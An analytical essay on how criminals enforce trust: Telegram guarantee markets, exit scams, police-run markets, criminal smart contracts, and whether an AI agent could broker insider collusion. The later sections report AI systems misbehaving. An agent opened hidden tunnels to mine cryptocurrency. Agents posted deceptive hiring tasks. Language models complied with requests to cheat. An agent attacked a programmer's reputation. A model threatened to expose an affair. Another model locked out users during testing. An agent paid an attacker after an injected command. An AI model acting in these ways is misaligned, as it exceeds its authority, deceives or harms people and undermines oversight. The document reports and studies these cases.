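Online anonymity makes it even harder than usual for criminals to judge a partner's character or enforce an agreement. For *Honour Among (Cyber)thieves?*, Lusthaus (2018) interviewed former cybercriminals to find out why they still cooperate so widely. He identifies four mechanisms: reputation, appearance, performance and enforcement. He also thinks offline contact may help, so some people who cooperate online may not be complete strangers.

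Someone who cheats a coworker will still see them at work the next morning, but a seller on a criminal forum can take a buyer's money, drop his username and come back under another. Buyers therefore distrust every new name, including those of honest newcomers. Greene (2024), in *Trusting the Untrustworthy*, cites George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only a low price. Owners of good cars then stop selling, and trade may collapse.

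Ratings are one way to deter cheating. Buyers score each sale, so a seller's username becomes more valuable over time, and he loses it if he cheats. But a seller can praise himself from other accounts, and one who plans to retire can take payment for a last batch of orders and disappear without delivering them.

Escrow doesn't require traders to have a long record. The buyer pays the market, the seller delivers, and the market releases the money when the buyer confirms delivery. But the buyer can falsely claim that nothing arrived, so a moderator has to arbitrate. A dispute over a cryptocurrency transfer can be easy to settle, because anyone can look up the transfer on a public ledger. It is much harder to establish whether a stolen card number still worked when the buyer received it.

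These services closely resemble the version of the dice game in which a third player holds the winnings, but there is no comparison group, so nobody can observe how much of the trade would have happened without the guarantee.

### What Huione Guarantee guaranteed

The largest guarantee services have operated in Chinese-language chat groups on the messaging app Telegram. Tom Robinson, a founder of the blockchain-analysis firm Elliptic, describes them in RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*. Merchants in these groups sell stolen personal data, fake investment websites and money laundering to online scammers. Many of these customers run compounds where an estimated 300,000 trafficked workers commit fraud under threat of torture. Customers pay in USDT, a cryptocurrency that its issuer, Tether, keeps at about one dollar.

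Each merchant leaves a deposit with the marketplace, which can use it to compensate customers who don't get what they paid for. Customers then don't need to know who the merchant is. Tajin Group, a Chinese-speaking crew that sells phishing and laundering services, has bought and sold at least 100 Telegram usernames, according to IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026), a summary of research by the security firm Recorded Future. Customers would struggle to track such a vendor's reputation across names, but a deposit would still give them some protection.

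The protection has a limit, because one deposit covers all of a merchant's customers. Suppose a merchant has deposited $20,000 and takes payment in advance. If thirty customers have each paid him $1,000 for work he hasn't done, he can keep the $30,000, forfeit his deposit, and come out $10,000 ahead. He stays honest only if his future profits on the market are worth more than that. Escrow doesn't have this weakness, since the amount the market holds rises with each order.

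In *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*, Reddick (2026) describes Xinbi Guarantee, a rival of Huione, as an escrow service that guaranteed payment to providers. Together, deposits and escrow can protect both sides of a sale.

The marketplaces also require a vendor to use only one of them at a time. IntelFusions reports that Tajin followed this rule by ceasing to trade on a market called Dabai before it opened on Xinbi around May 2026. The rule may keep a vendor's deposit and record in one place, and it protects each marketplace from competition. Tajin's move suggests that a vendor can start again elsewhere fairly easily.

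Many of the purchases are small. Shortly before US authorities shut Xinbi's channels, the analysis firm Chainalysis traced some of the market's trade for Bloomberg. Exame's *IA impulsiona economia de golpes maior que o tráfico de drogas* (2026) reports that the firm found one buyer who paid $834 to a data supplier and another who paid $9,150 to a seller of AI and deepfake software. A customer who loses $834 can try another supplier, but Anna has $900,000 at stake, and her main fear is that Ben will inform. As these accounts describe them, neither the deposit nor the escrow compensates a customer whose supplier talks to the police.

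### How large the markets were

Robinson estimates that Huione Guarantee handled at least $31 billion in transactions after it opened in 2021. He puts the totals for two dark-web markets, Silk Road and AlphaBay, at $216 million and about $1 billion. The US Treasury's financial-crime agency, FinCEN, found in May 2025 that the whole Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, had laundered at least $4 billion in illicit proceeds between August 2021 and January 2025.

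FinCEN tried to count the proceeds of crime, whereas a marketplace's transaction volume does not separate those out and can include the same money several times as it passes from scammer to launderer and onwards. The $31 billion therefore shows that a great many people used the guarantee, but it is a poor measure of what victims lost.

Estimates for Xinbi vary even more. The US Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* estimates over $24 billion since about 2022. Elliptic also estimates at least $24 billion, but it helped the US Secret Service trace Xinbi's wallets, so the two estimates may not be independent. TRM Labs, an Elliptic competitor, puts the total above $36 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OFAC Sanctions Chinese Scam Platform Xinbi Guarantee*.

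TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* covers events up to at least January 2026 and gives a total twice TRM's earlier figure. Robinson reported that Xinbi was handling $35 million a day in 2026, but eight months at that rate would add only about $8.5 billion, so TRM presumably also widened the set of wallets it counted.

### Closures and successors

On 1 May 2025, FinCEN proposed cutting Huione Group off from the US financial system. On 13 May, Telegram removed channels belonging to Huione Guarantee and Xinbi, according to TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services*. Huione announced that its marketplace would close and encouraged its merchants to move to another, Tudou Guarantee. Huione had bought 30% of Tudou in December 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026).

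Governments kept up the pressure on Huione after the marketplace closed. In October 2025, FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025) made the proposal final and barred American banks from keeping correspondent accounts for the group. Foreign institutions use these accounts to reach the dollar system. China secured the extradition of Huione's chairman, Li Xiong, in April 2026. In June, the US Justice Department seized a cloud computing account that had helped run Huione Guarantee. On the same day, FinCEN proposed extending its ban to a company called H-Pay Service and to any successor.

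| Market | Estimated transactions | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huione Guarantee (later Haowang Guarantee) | At least $31 billion | Closed in May 2025 after Telegram's ban |
| Tudou Guarantee | $14.6 billion | Closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police |
| Xinbi Guarantee | $24 billion to $36 billion | Lost its main channels and $52.8 million in September 2026 |

Much of the trade moved elsewhere. TRM Labs found that Xinbi's inflows nearly doubled to $8.9 billion by late 2025, while Huione's fell by almost 100% and Tudou's by more than 70%. U.S. Treasury officials also concluded that criminals had moved their business to Xinbi, which offered much the same services to some of the same customers.

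Accounts differ on whether Telegram acted against Xinbi. Reddick writes that it did not, despite pleas from researchers. Robinson writes that Telegram banned Xinbi's channels in May 2025 and that Xinbi opened new ones. Telegram later said, when asked, that it had decided to stop prohibiting guarantee markets because they gave Chinese users a way around their country's capital controls. TRM's dated account of the ban supports Robinson, and Reddick's description fits the period after it.

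Britain sanctioned Xinbi in March 2026, and the United States followed on 9 September. A court authorised the seizure of its Telegram channels, and American authorities took $52.8 million from 52 wallets with Tether's help. That was about a day and a half of Xinbi's trade. The damage to its guarantee may be larger, because Xinbi had been holding money in a currency that Tether could freeze, so anyone who trusted Xinbi with a payment was also relying on Tether not to help the police.

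Elliptic argues that merchants must now expect a freeze at any time, and that this "undermines the core mechanism" of such markets. Elliptic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the tracing that makes freezes possible. But Xinbi's administrators seem to have been worried too. They publicly condemned Tether and announced a move to USDD, a similar currency that is harder to seize.

As far as published reports show, Xinbi's main channels were still offline in early October 2026. Robinson expects its operators to try to relaunch but to find it very difficult under sanctions. Dozens of similar marketplaces remain, and it is too soon to tell whether Xinbi's customers have moved to them, the way Huione's customers moved to Xinbi.

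### When the operator takes the money

When a market holds its customers' money, its administrators can steal it. Users call this an exit scam. In March 2015 the administrators of Evolution, then one of the largest dark-web drug markets, disappeared with about $12 million in bitcoin. In April 2019 the administrators of Wall Street Market took about $11 million from escrow and user accounts, according to American prosecutors. German police arrested three men within days.

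An operator's temptation to steal the escrow depends on the market's fee and how long it holds each payment. A market that charges 1% and holds payments for three days has three days' worth of trade in escrow at any moment, and earns 1% of a day's trade each day. Stealing the escrow is therefore worth 300 days of fees, before counting any deposits. That is more than the operator would earn honestly if he expects the police to shut the market down next month, but less if he expects it to last several more years.

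Market size cancels out of this calculation, so a large market is no safer than a small one with the same fee and delay. A shrinking market is more dangerous than a growing one. Police pressure also makes the remaining operators less trustworthy, as Dixit's model of private enforcement predicts. Huione's stake in Tudou may have had the opposite effect, because its owners could keep earning from the same merchants after the closure and so had less reason to rob them.

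Operators can also extort money from users. In March 2024 the administrator of Incognito Market, a dark-web drug market, kept his customers' funds and then demanded between $100 and $20,000 from individual users, threatening to publish records of their orders, including messages they believed the site had encrypted or deleted. American police arrested a Taiwanese man, Rui-Siang Lin, that May, and he later pleaded guilty to running the market. In 2019 a moderator of Wall Street Market had also tried to extort customers by threatening to give their details to the police.

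These cases support the earlier argument that Anna should worry most about what her broker knows. A customer with $200 in escrow at Incognito could lose that money to theft, but he could lose far more if the market threatened to reveal his orders.

### When the operator is the police

Customers usually notice an exit scam quickly, but they may not notice if the police take over a market and keep it running. Keith Mularski, an FBI agent, helped run DarkMarket, a forum for stolen card data, until October 2008, when the FBI announced 56 arrests.

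A larger police operation targeted Hansa, a drug market. German police arrested its two administrators, and Dutch police took over the site on 20 June 2017 and ran it for a month. In early July, American authorities and their partners shut AlphaBay, the biggest market of the time, and many of its users looked for another market. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported that new registrations at Hansa rose eightfold. The Dutch police closed the site on 20 July and revealed that they had been running it.

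Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the police had watched about 27,000 transactions and collected some data on 420,000 users, including at least 10,000 home addresses. They had arrested about a dozen of the leading sellers. There were far fewer arrests than exposed customers, partly because many buyers lived abroad and had bought small amounts.

Hansa's operators could see every seller's customers, as well as messages in disputes between people who had never dealt with each other before. The market protected its users from each other by acting as an intermediary, and this role allowed the police to reach all of them through the market at once.

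ANOM was a supposedly secure phone service whose customers paid for protection from eavesdroppers; it did not offer escrow. After police broke up an earlier phone company called Phantom Secure in 2018, an informant who had been developing ANOM as a successor offered it to the FBI in the hope of a lighter sentence. The FBI also paid him $120,000 plus expenses. He sold the phones through distributors whom criminals already trusted, so people who didn't know it was a trap sincerely vouched for it.

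The FBI and the Australian Federal Police eventually had access to the messages of more than 12,000 devices used by over 300 criminal groups in more than 100 countries. On 8 June 2021, they and Europol announced over 800 arrests. As with Hansa, a competitor's closure had brought in customers. Active users rose from about 3,000 to 9,000 after American prosecutors charged the head of Sky Global, another phone company, that March.

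The informant behind ANOM, who could deliver thousands of customers, made the trade that the model predicts for a broker under arrest.

### Whether trade recovered

In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2020), ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues used bitcoin transactions to study 24 unexpected market closures. Most users who moved went to a single surviving market, usually the largest, and their trading recovered quickly. The study follows users who kept trading, so it is less informative about how many quit.

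The police operation against Hansa seems to have done more lasting damage than an ordinary closure. In *Lost in the Dream?*, Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) tracked sellers who moved to another market, Dream. Sellers from Hansa were more likely than those from AlphaBay to change their usernames and encryption keys. They had to because the police might have been watching the old ones. But a seller with a new name has no ratings, so the operation destroyed some of the reputation that helps strangers to trade.

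Demand for encrypted phones also continued after ANOM ended. In September 2024, Europol announced the takedown of Ghost, another encrypted service with criminal customers around the world.

People kept using brokers after learning that the police might be running them, which can be reasonable for a small buyer. If he would lose three times as much from exposure as he gains from a purchase, he needs the market to be only 75% reliable. Anna needs a broker who is at least 91.8% reliable even if Ben is perfectly reliable, so she would have to stay away if one market in ten were a police operation. The recovery of the drug markets is therefore good evidence that fear of the broker doesn't stop low-stakes trade, but it doesn't show how the same fear affects people with careers to lose.

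### Code that holds the money

Many of these failures come from giving the money to a person. A smart contract, a blockchain program that holds funds and pays them out when coded conditions are met, might remove the need for that person. Juels, Kosba and Shi explored this possibility in *The Ring of Gyges* (2016) to warn designers before such contracts became common.

"The Ring of Gyges: Investigating the Future of Criminal Smart Contracts" centers on the idea of a "commission-fair" contract, under which either the crime happens and the criminal gets paid, or neither happens. The contract works like escrow for a sale, but has no administrator who could run off with the funds or be arrested and persuaded to talk.

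A program can act as escrow only if it can check that the promised act was done. Juels and colleagues considered three kinds of crime. The sale of leaked documents is the easiest to check, because a program can confirm that digital material matches what the seller promised. For a stolen cryptographic key, a mathematical proof can show that the thief has it. Crimes in the physical world, such as arson, are harder, since the program has to learn about them from an outside source such as a trustworthy news feed.

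Even digital performance can be deceptive. The owner of the key could claim the reward by submitting it and then cancelling it, which would leave the buyer with a worthless key. A contract therefore has to define performance much more carefully than two people who understand each other would need to. Juels and colleagues also discussed a safeguard, a blockchain on which appointed trustees could disable a criminal contract, though this would bring back some of the trust in people that blockchains were meant to avoid.

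Some criminal services rent out software that tricks people into signing away their cryptocurrency, and a smart contract automatically divides the stolen money between the software's operators and the affiliates who find the victims. Affiliates don't have to trust the operators to pay them, because both receive their shares in the same transaction. In *Unmasking the Shadow Economy* (2025), Bowen He and colleagues found nearly 2,000 of these profit-sharing contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

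There is much less evidence of contracts that pay for crimes in the physical world. In 2018 users of Augur, a betting platform built on smart contracts, opened bets on whether particular public figures would die by a certain date. Such a bet could in principle reward a killer who wagered on the right day. The bets attracted little money, and no known killing followed. There also seems to be no well-documented case of two employees using a smart contract to enforce a conspiracy against their employer.

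### Why code cannot check silence

Such a contract could address Anna and Ben's fear that one of them will keep all of the stolen $200,000. If the money arrived in cryptocurrency, a program could send half to each of them. But their employer pays its suppliers by bank transfer, so they would first have to convert the money, probably with help from someone else who might cheat them or talk.

The colluders' greater fear is that one of them will inform, and a program has no way to check that none of them will. It can confirm that a payment has arrived, but a promise of silence is never complete, because someone who has kept quiet for ten years could still inform tomorrow. An informer would probably talk in a confidential interview that leaves no trace on any ledger.

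A deposit that Ben forfeits if he informs has the same problem. In the model, he had to deposit $300,000 when there was no broker's fee. If the contract returns the deposit after a year, he can inform the next day without losing it. If it keeps the deposit longer, he loses about $15,000 a year in interest at 5%, which would use up his $100,000 share in less than seven years. Few clerks or managers have $300,000 to deposit anyway.

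If the contract instead responded to a public event, such as a criminal charge against Anna, Ben could lose his deposit without having talked, because charges may also follow a routine audit. With a 5% chance that auditors discover the fraud, a loyal Ben would have an expected loss of $15,000. A disloyal Ben could ask prosecutors to delay the charges until he had his money back, or to cover the loss with a reward. A human enforcer could at least ask around and form a view about who had talked. Whoever decides on the payout, whether a person or an AI agent, needs to know who talked, and storing the money in code doesn't provide that information.

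The blockchain also keeps a permanent public record of the deposits and payments. Investigators who connect one of the accounts to Anna or Ben can read that record years later, even if both have kept quiet.

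## Could an AI system be the broker?

A smart contract can hold Anna and Ben's money, but it can't talk to them or judge who has betrayed whom. An AI agent (an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as messaging, browsing or payment) can at least try to do both. It could approach Anna and Ben separately, carry offers between them, look at evidence and decide when to release a deposit. That makes it a closer substitute for a human guarantor than a smart contract is.

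### A person's tool, or a system with its own aims

An AI agent might arrange a crime because somebody told it to, or because it chose a criminal way to reach a lawful goal. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal analysis of agents that hire people, gives an example of each. A user who wants to rob a bank has an agent hire people to rent and drive a van. Another user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has set up a pyramid scheme. Researchers call the second agent misaligned because its behaviour departs from what the people responsible for it intended.

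If a person runs the agent, Anna is dealing with a human broker who has better tools. He can read what she tells the agent, take the deposits, and trade her name for a lighter sentence. A misaligned system acting alone faces no prison sentence, but Anna would know much less about what it wants. It may be a buyer rather than a broker if it wants the $200,000 for itself or wants two people to disable a safeguard. Such a buyer, like the gamblers of 1919, has little reason to keep paying once it has what it wants.

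A buyer can afford offers that would bankrupt a guarantor whose only income is fees. In the earlier example, a guarantor who promised Anna $600,000 in compensation lost $73,000 on average when Ben was 85% reliable. A buyer who valued the act at more than $73,000 could accept that loss. The buyer could also add $800,000 to Anna's $100,000, and she would then need Ben to be only 50% reliable instead of 90%. A rich human could make the same offers, so a misaligned system would add a new kind of buyer to an existing problem. Anna would still have to believe that the system would pay.

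There is very little evidence of misaligned AI systems recruiting anyone. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that, without being asked, opened hidden network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency. The agent was acquiring resources, but it did not hire or bribe anyone to help.

### Payment without trust

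In a position paper they have since revised, Marino and Juels argue that agents with cryptocurrency could cause new kinds of harm. (Juels also co-wrote *The Ring of Gyges*.) They point out that cryptocurrency payments are hard to stop or reverse, and that the accounts carry no names. Smart contracts also make payment possible without trust, creating a danger they call "automaticity". An agent could attract collaborators because anyone who meets the contract's conditions is sure to be paid. The collaborators might not know that they were working for an AI system. The offer could also outlast the agent, because the contract keeps running after somebody shuts the agent down.

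Marino and Juels expect automatic payment to matter among criminals, who tend not to trust each other and can't go to court. Doubt about payment may well be the main obstacle for someone selling a stolen password, but for Anna it is a smaller obstacle than the fear that Ben will inform on her. Marino and Juels cite von Lampe and Johansen on criminals' lack of legal recourse, but the smugglers in that study often worked together without much trust. Automatic payment may therefore remove an obstacle that small offenders already ignore, while leaving the fear of being informed on, which stops people with careers to lose.

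An AI broker would help an outside buyer more than it would help the two insiders. Anna has no reason to believe a stranger's promise of $800,000, but she could trust a contract that already holds the money, provided the program uses the same definition of a completed job as she does.

Marino and Juels also give the arguments against their own view. Most people eventually need to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and many exchanges check their customers' identities. Issuers of stablecoins like USDT can freeze them. Investigators can sometimes trace payments through the public ledger. The Ethereum blockchain has reversed transactions at least once, and some smart contracts include a way to stop them. The danger of misaligned AI may also be exaggerated. Critics might add that AI agents would be committing familiar blockchain crimes. Marino and Juels reply that agents can act on a larger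 scale, make their own mistakes and adopt harmful intermediate goals.

They believe lax exchanges and issuers leave large gaps in these controls. A professional launderer may know where the gaps are, but an accounts clerk probably doesn't. Her bank can see her salary, and an unexplained $900,000 would be much harder to spend than $100,000. The larger the reward a buyer uses to overcome the clerk's distrust of Ben, the more she has to fear from an ordinary identity check.

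As one safeguard, Marino and Juels suggest a wallet from which an agent can spend only if a human, or a more trusted agent, also signs. As at Anna's company, this two-person rule would depend on the signatories not colluding.

### Agents that hire strangers

AI agents can already hire people through RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described it as probably a gimmick. In one early listing, an AI system offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign". Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reported that more than 160,000 people had signed up when only 81 agents were posting jobs. RentAHuman now advertises over 787,000 profiles.

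Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through channels meant for software, and the rest through the website. A person can use the software channels too, so agents acting alone did not necessarily post all 99. But one account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, which would be hard to do by hand. The median pay was $25.

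Many of the jobs were harmless. Krook quotes an agent's request for someone to meet "my human David" outside a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Others, such as creating email accounts in bulk, were not harmless. Four listings were for people to stand in for somebody else at work, including one for a native English speaker to handle another person's job interviews with "discretion".

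The person who takes such a job may not know what it is for, because an AI agent could divide a crime into errands that each look innocent. English law treats someone who unknowingly carries out another's crime as an "innocent agent", but according to Krook, a worker who suspects the truth and avoids asking may still be guilty.

Two-person controls make it much harder for either person to take part unknowingly. The US Air Force requires both people to know the task well enough to spot a wrong act, and Ben sees the supplier's name and the amount before he signs. An AI system might forge the paperwork so well that he signed in good faith. That would be fraud against Ben rather than collusion, which requires both him and Anna to know what they are doing. The company would then depend on Ben to notice the forgery, and distrust between him and Anna would play no part.

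RentAHuman therefore shows that software can recruit people for errands, which was not Anna's problem. Mehta and Deshkumar studied listings addressed to the general public, and Marino and Juels base their argument about collaborators on an invented scenario. Neither paper documents an AI system guaranteeing a deal between two insiders.

### Cheating through a machine

An AI broker might also change how many people are willing to cheat. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In one, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn 60 cents by reporting a six every time, whatever the die showed. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it. Those who used the program differed in how they instructed it.

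| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They gave the program a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were nearly the same in a second experiment, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues think a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without spelling it out. Even writing explicit rules made people less honest than reporting for themselves, which the researchers had not expected.

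They then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, both for human agents and for large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In the die task, people asked for about as much cheating from the models as from humans, but the models complied more often. When the instructions called for cheating on every roll, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79%. In a similar experiment, participants could hide their earnings from a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across both tasks, humans complied with only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing lost them money. The models complied with about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

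These models are now old, the sums were tiny, and Köbis and colleagues note that neither task gave people a chance to collude. The experiments therefore measure willingness to cheat but not trust in a partner. Giving a machine a vague instruction might make stealing feel less wrong, much as using a human go-between seems to, without making Ben any more reliable.

Anna might also find worse partners through an AI broker. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites research by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much with a machine as with a person, and dishonest people preferred the machine. If that preference carries over to brokers, an AI broker would attract less reliable clients. Suppose half of corruptible people are reliable, but only a third of those who would use an AI broker are. Allowing for the fee,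 Anna would then need evidence about Ben that is 22 times as likely to come from a reliable partner as from an unreliable one, instead of 11 times.

### How much of the broker's work can it do?

A broker between insiders could not advertise for partners on a public website, so it would have to guess who was corruptible and approach them. How well an AI system would do this is conjecture. Suppose a company has 1,000 people who can sign payments, 100 of whom are corruptible. A system that picks out 90% of the corruptible people and 10% of the honest ones would produce a list of 90 corruptible people and 90 honest ones. If half of the honest people report the approach, each approach has a one-in-four chance of alerting the company, and the chance that ten approaches all go unreported is about 6%.

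A report would hurt the broker less than it would hurt Anna, since its operator could start again under another name. Colluders therefore benefit from having a machine ask the question. But the company would then know that somebody was looking for corrupt staff, and the broker needs Ben in particular, because he countersigns Anna's payments.

Vouching for Ben is harder than encouraging Anna. Krook describes how Jaswant Singh Chail told an AI companion in 2021 that he meant to kill the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason Chail went ahead. But Chail acted alone and needed no assurance about a partner. A chatbot can praise Ben just as easily whether he is loyal or treacherous, so its praise is not evidence of his loyalty. A system with records of thousands of past conspiracies might learn to predict who will inform,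 but most conspiracies leave no record and informers often stay anonymous.

AI agents already hold money, and some have mishandled it. Marino and Juels describe one called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 to an attacker who had secretly given it a command. Anna's deposit would be safer with a simple program. An AI system could use judgement about when to release the money, but a partner who can talk to the system can also try to persuade it to release the money early.

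Human workers have had trouble with escrow too. RentAHuman says it holds payments in escrow, but the website itself provides this service, and it covers only workers whom an employer has accepted. Mehta and Deshkumar report that one of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page, and sent a screenshot as proof. The employer never accepted the application or paid.

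Checking performance is more promising, because an agent can pay people to observe what it cannot. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one on RentAHuman. About 37% asked for photographs, 31% for proof of the worker's identity and 19% for repeated checks. These are only requests, and the posters had already cancelled more than half of the listings. Mehta and Deshkumar found an automated system that paid people to phone an organisation and send the answers back to its software.

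With that help, it could probably confirm whether a payment had left the company, but it could not confirm that Ben had kept quiet, for the same reason that a smart contract can't. And if people lie more readily to machines, the broker's own clients are likely to lie to it.

AI systems have also attacked or threatened people's reputations. Krook reports that in early 2026 an agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code, and that in an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, a model threatened to reveal a user's affair. Neither system was enforcing a bargain. A threat to expose Ben's part in the theft has little force once he has told the police about it himself. To use violence, an AI broker would have to hire people, and each of them could also inform the police.

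Current systems come closest to providing the last service, keeping the partners unknown to each other. On RentAHuman, 300 of the 303 listings labelled the employer as human, including all 99 that came through software channels, so workers had no reliable way to tell who or what had hired them. Krook imagines teams of agents that each manage a few people who don't know about the others, like cells in a terrorist organisation. This might suit insiders in different firms, but not Anna and Ben, because their signatures are on the same invoice.

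### Promises that an agent cannot break

Researchers who want AI agents to do lawful business also have reasons to make promises binding. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, say that agents that can bind themselves can cooperate where they would otherwise distrust each other, but can also make more believable threats or lock themselves into a mistake. Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, include commitment devices among the shared systems that agents may need. They also propose ways to link agents to identifiable people and to undo harmful actions, both of which would hinder a criminal broker.

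*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a detailed design in which two parties write their agreement in a precise formal language and place an agent inside a sealed system called the Airlock. Before each action, such as making a payment, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the agreement. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. The agent's intentions therefore don't matter, because even a hostile agent can't act without a valid proof.

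In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. When a fraudster sends a message asking for the passport, the Airlock blocks it from being sent. The agency's €300 fee stays in escrow until the agent proves that it has booked the hotels and obtained the visa, and the family can't withhold the fee after that.

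The passport clause matters most for a guarantor. A human broker can always decide to talk, but an AI broker under a similar clause might be unable to pass on its clients' names, whatever anyone offered its operator. If this worked, it would remove the weakness that undid so many human brokers. This is an extrapolation, because Ciliberto and colleagues designed the system for lawful agreements and developed it for one agent under one contract. The parties would also still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does in the world. Two clerks planning a single theft would struggle to judge any of these, and a formal contract for the theft would be strong evidence against them.

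The contract also binds only the agent, so Ben can go to the police without going through the Airlock. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties name an "expert", such as a particular AI model, to decide questions that can't be settled by formula. Anna and Ben could have the expert decide whether one of them had informed. The contract would make the expert's verdict final, but the expert would have no better way to find out the truth than anyone else.

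### Would colluders believe it?

An AI broker has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it for breaking a promise, but no court would enforce Anna's deal with a human broker either. The more important difference is that a human broker might fear informal punishment. Krook argues that punishing an AI system makes little sense, since its user can just open a new account. If clients can't effectively punish an AI broker, it needs some other reason to treat them well.

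An AI broker could also be more discreet because it has nothing to fear. Siino and Burns both ended up giving evidence, but immunity or a lighter sentence would not induce an AI system to do the same. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026), a proposal for agents that trade on their own account, observes that nobody can compel an agent to testify. But investigators may not need its testimony if they can get hold of its records, whereas they need a human broker's cooperation to learn what he remembers.

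The company that runs the system can often read the chat records first. Krook recounts how Anthropic identified Chinese hackers who had used a version of its model Claude to attack about thirty targets in 2025. He also cites the *New York Times* lawsuit against Microsoft as a precedent for courts ordering companies to preserve chat records. Köbis and colleagues similarly suggest that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

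The model might itself report its clients. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's testing, describes simulated cases of serious wrongdoing in which the model locked users out of computer systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. The testers had given it the tools to do this and told it to act boldly, so these cases are weak evidence about what a model would do in ordinary use, but even a small chance of being reported would matter to Anna.

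The models that Köbis and colleagues tested were very willing to help people cheat, but that gives Anna little protection, because a change of instructions could stop them. In the die task, all four models usually complied until the researchers added a flat prohibition at the end of the instructions. Whoever controls the instructions therefore controls whether the broker serves its client. A client who sees only the conversation can't tell what other instructions the broker has received, such as one to keep a copy for the police.

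Police could also run the whole service, as they did with Hansa and ANOM. An AI system that can hold many conversations at once would presumably save officers work, because they would not have to play every part. As with the drug markets, one fake service in ten would be enough to keep Anna away.

Smaller risks can add up to the same result. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the operator hands over the conversations, a 3% chance that the model reports them and a 3% chance that the broker is a police front. If these chances are independent, the broker is about 91.3% reliable. Anna needs at least 91.8%, so she should refuse however much she trusts Ben.

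Colluders could use a privately run model, so that no company reads their conversations with it. Krook notes that some openly available models don't require a user account, which makes their users harder to trace. Removing the operator's 3% would raise the broker's reliability to about 94.1%. Anna would then need Ben to be 97.6% reliable, compared with 90% without a broker, unless the broker also made Ben less likely to inform. Somebody must still run the private model. If Anna runs it, Ben has to trust her computer, and if a third person runs it, they both have to trust him. The Airlock is meant to solve this by letting both sides check which software is running, but they would again be relying on a mechanism that neither understands.

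Automatic payment better addresses the fear of theft. If a simple contract holds the deposits and the AI system can't move them, the operator can't steal them. But theft was the smaller of Anna's worries about the broker.

That leaves reputation. Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, reports on a network where agents make small automatic payments and build lasting reputations without human involvement. Xu proposes that agents pledge their reputations as security for debts, so that a default would damage their future business. He adds that a reputation should apply to only one kind of task. For example, an agent's excellent record of checking code is no evidence that it can keep a secret.

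A record of keeping secrets would also have to be long. A broker that is only 91.8% reliable would get through 36 deals without a betrayal about one time in twenty, so Anna would want to see at least that many clean deals. They would have to resemble hers and be old enough for any betrayal to have come to light. In the meantime, the operator might replace the model or change its instructions, and the record would no longer describe the current broker. Investigators could also use a published record to work out where to look. Nor would the record rule out a police front, because officers could keep every promise to small clients while they waited for a larger one.
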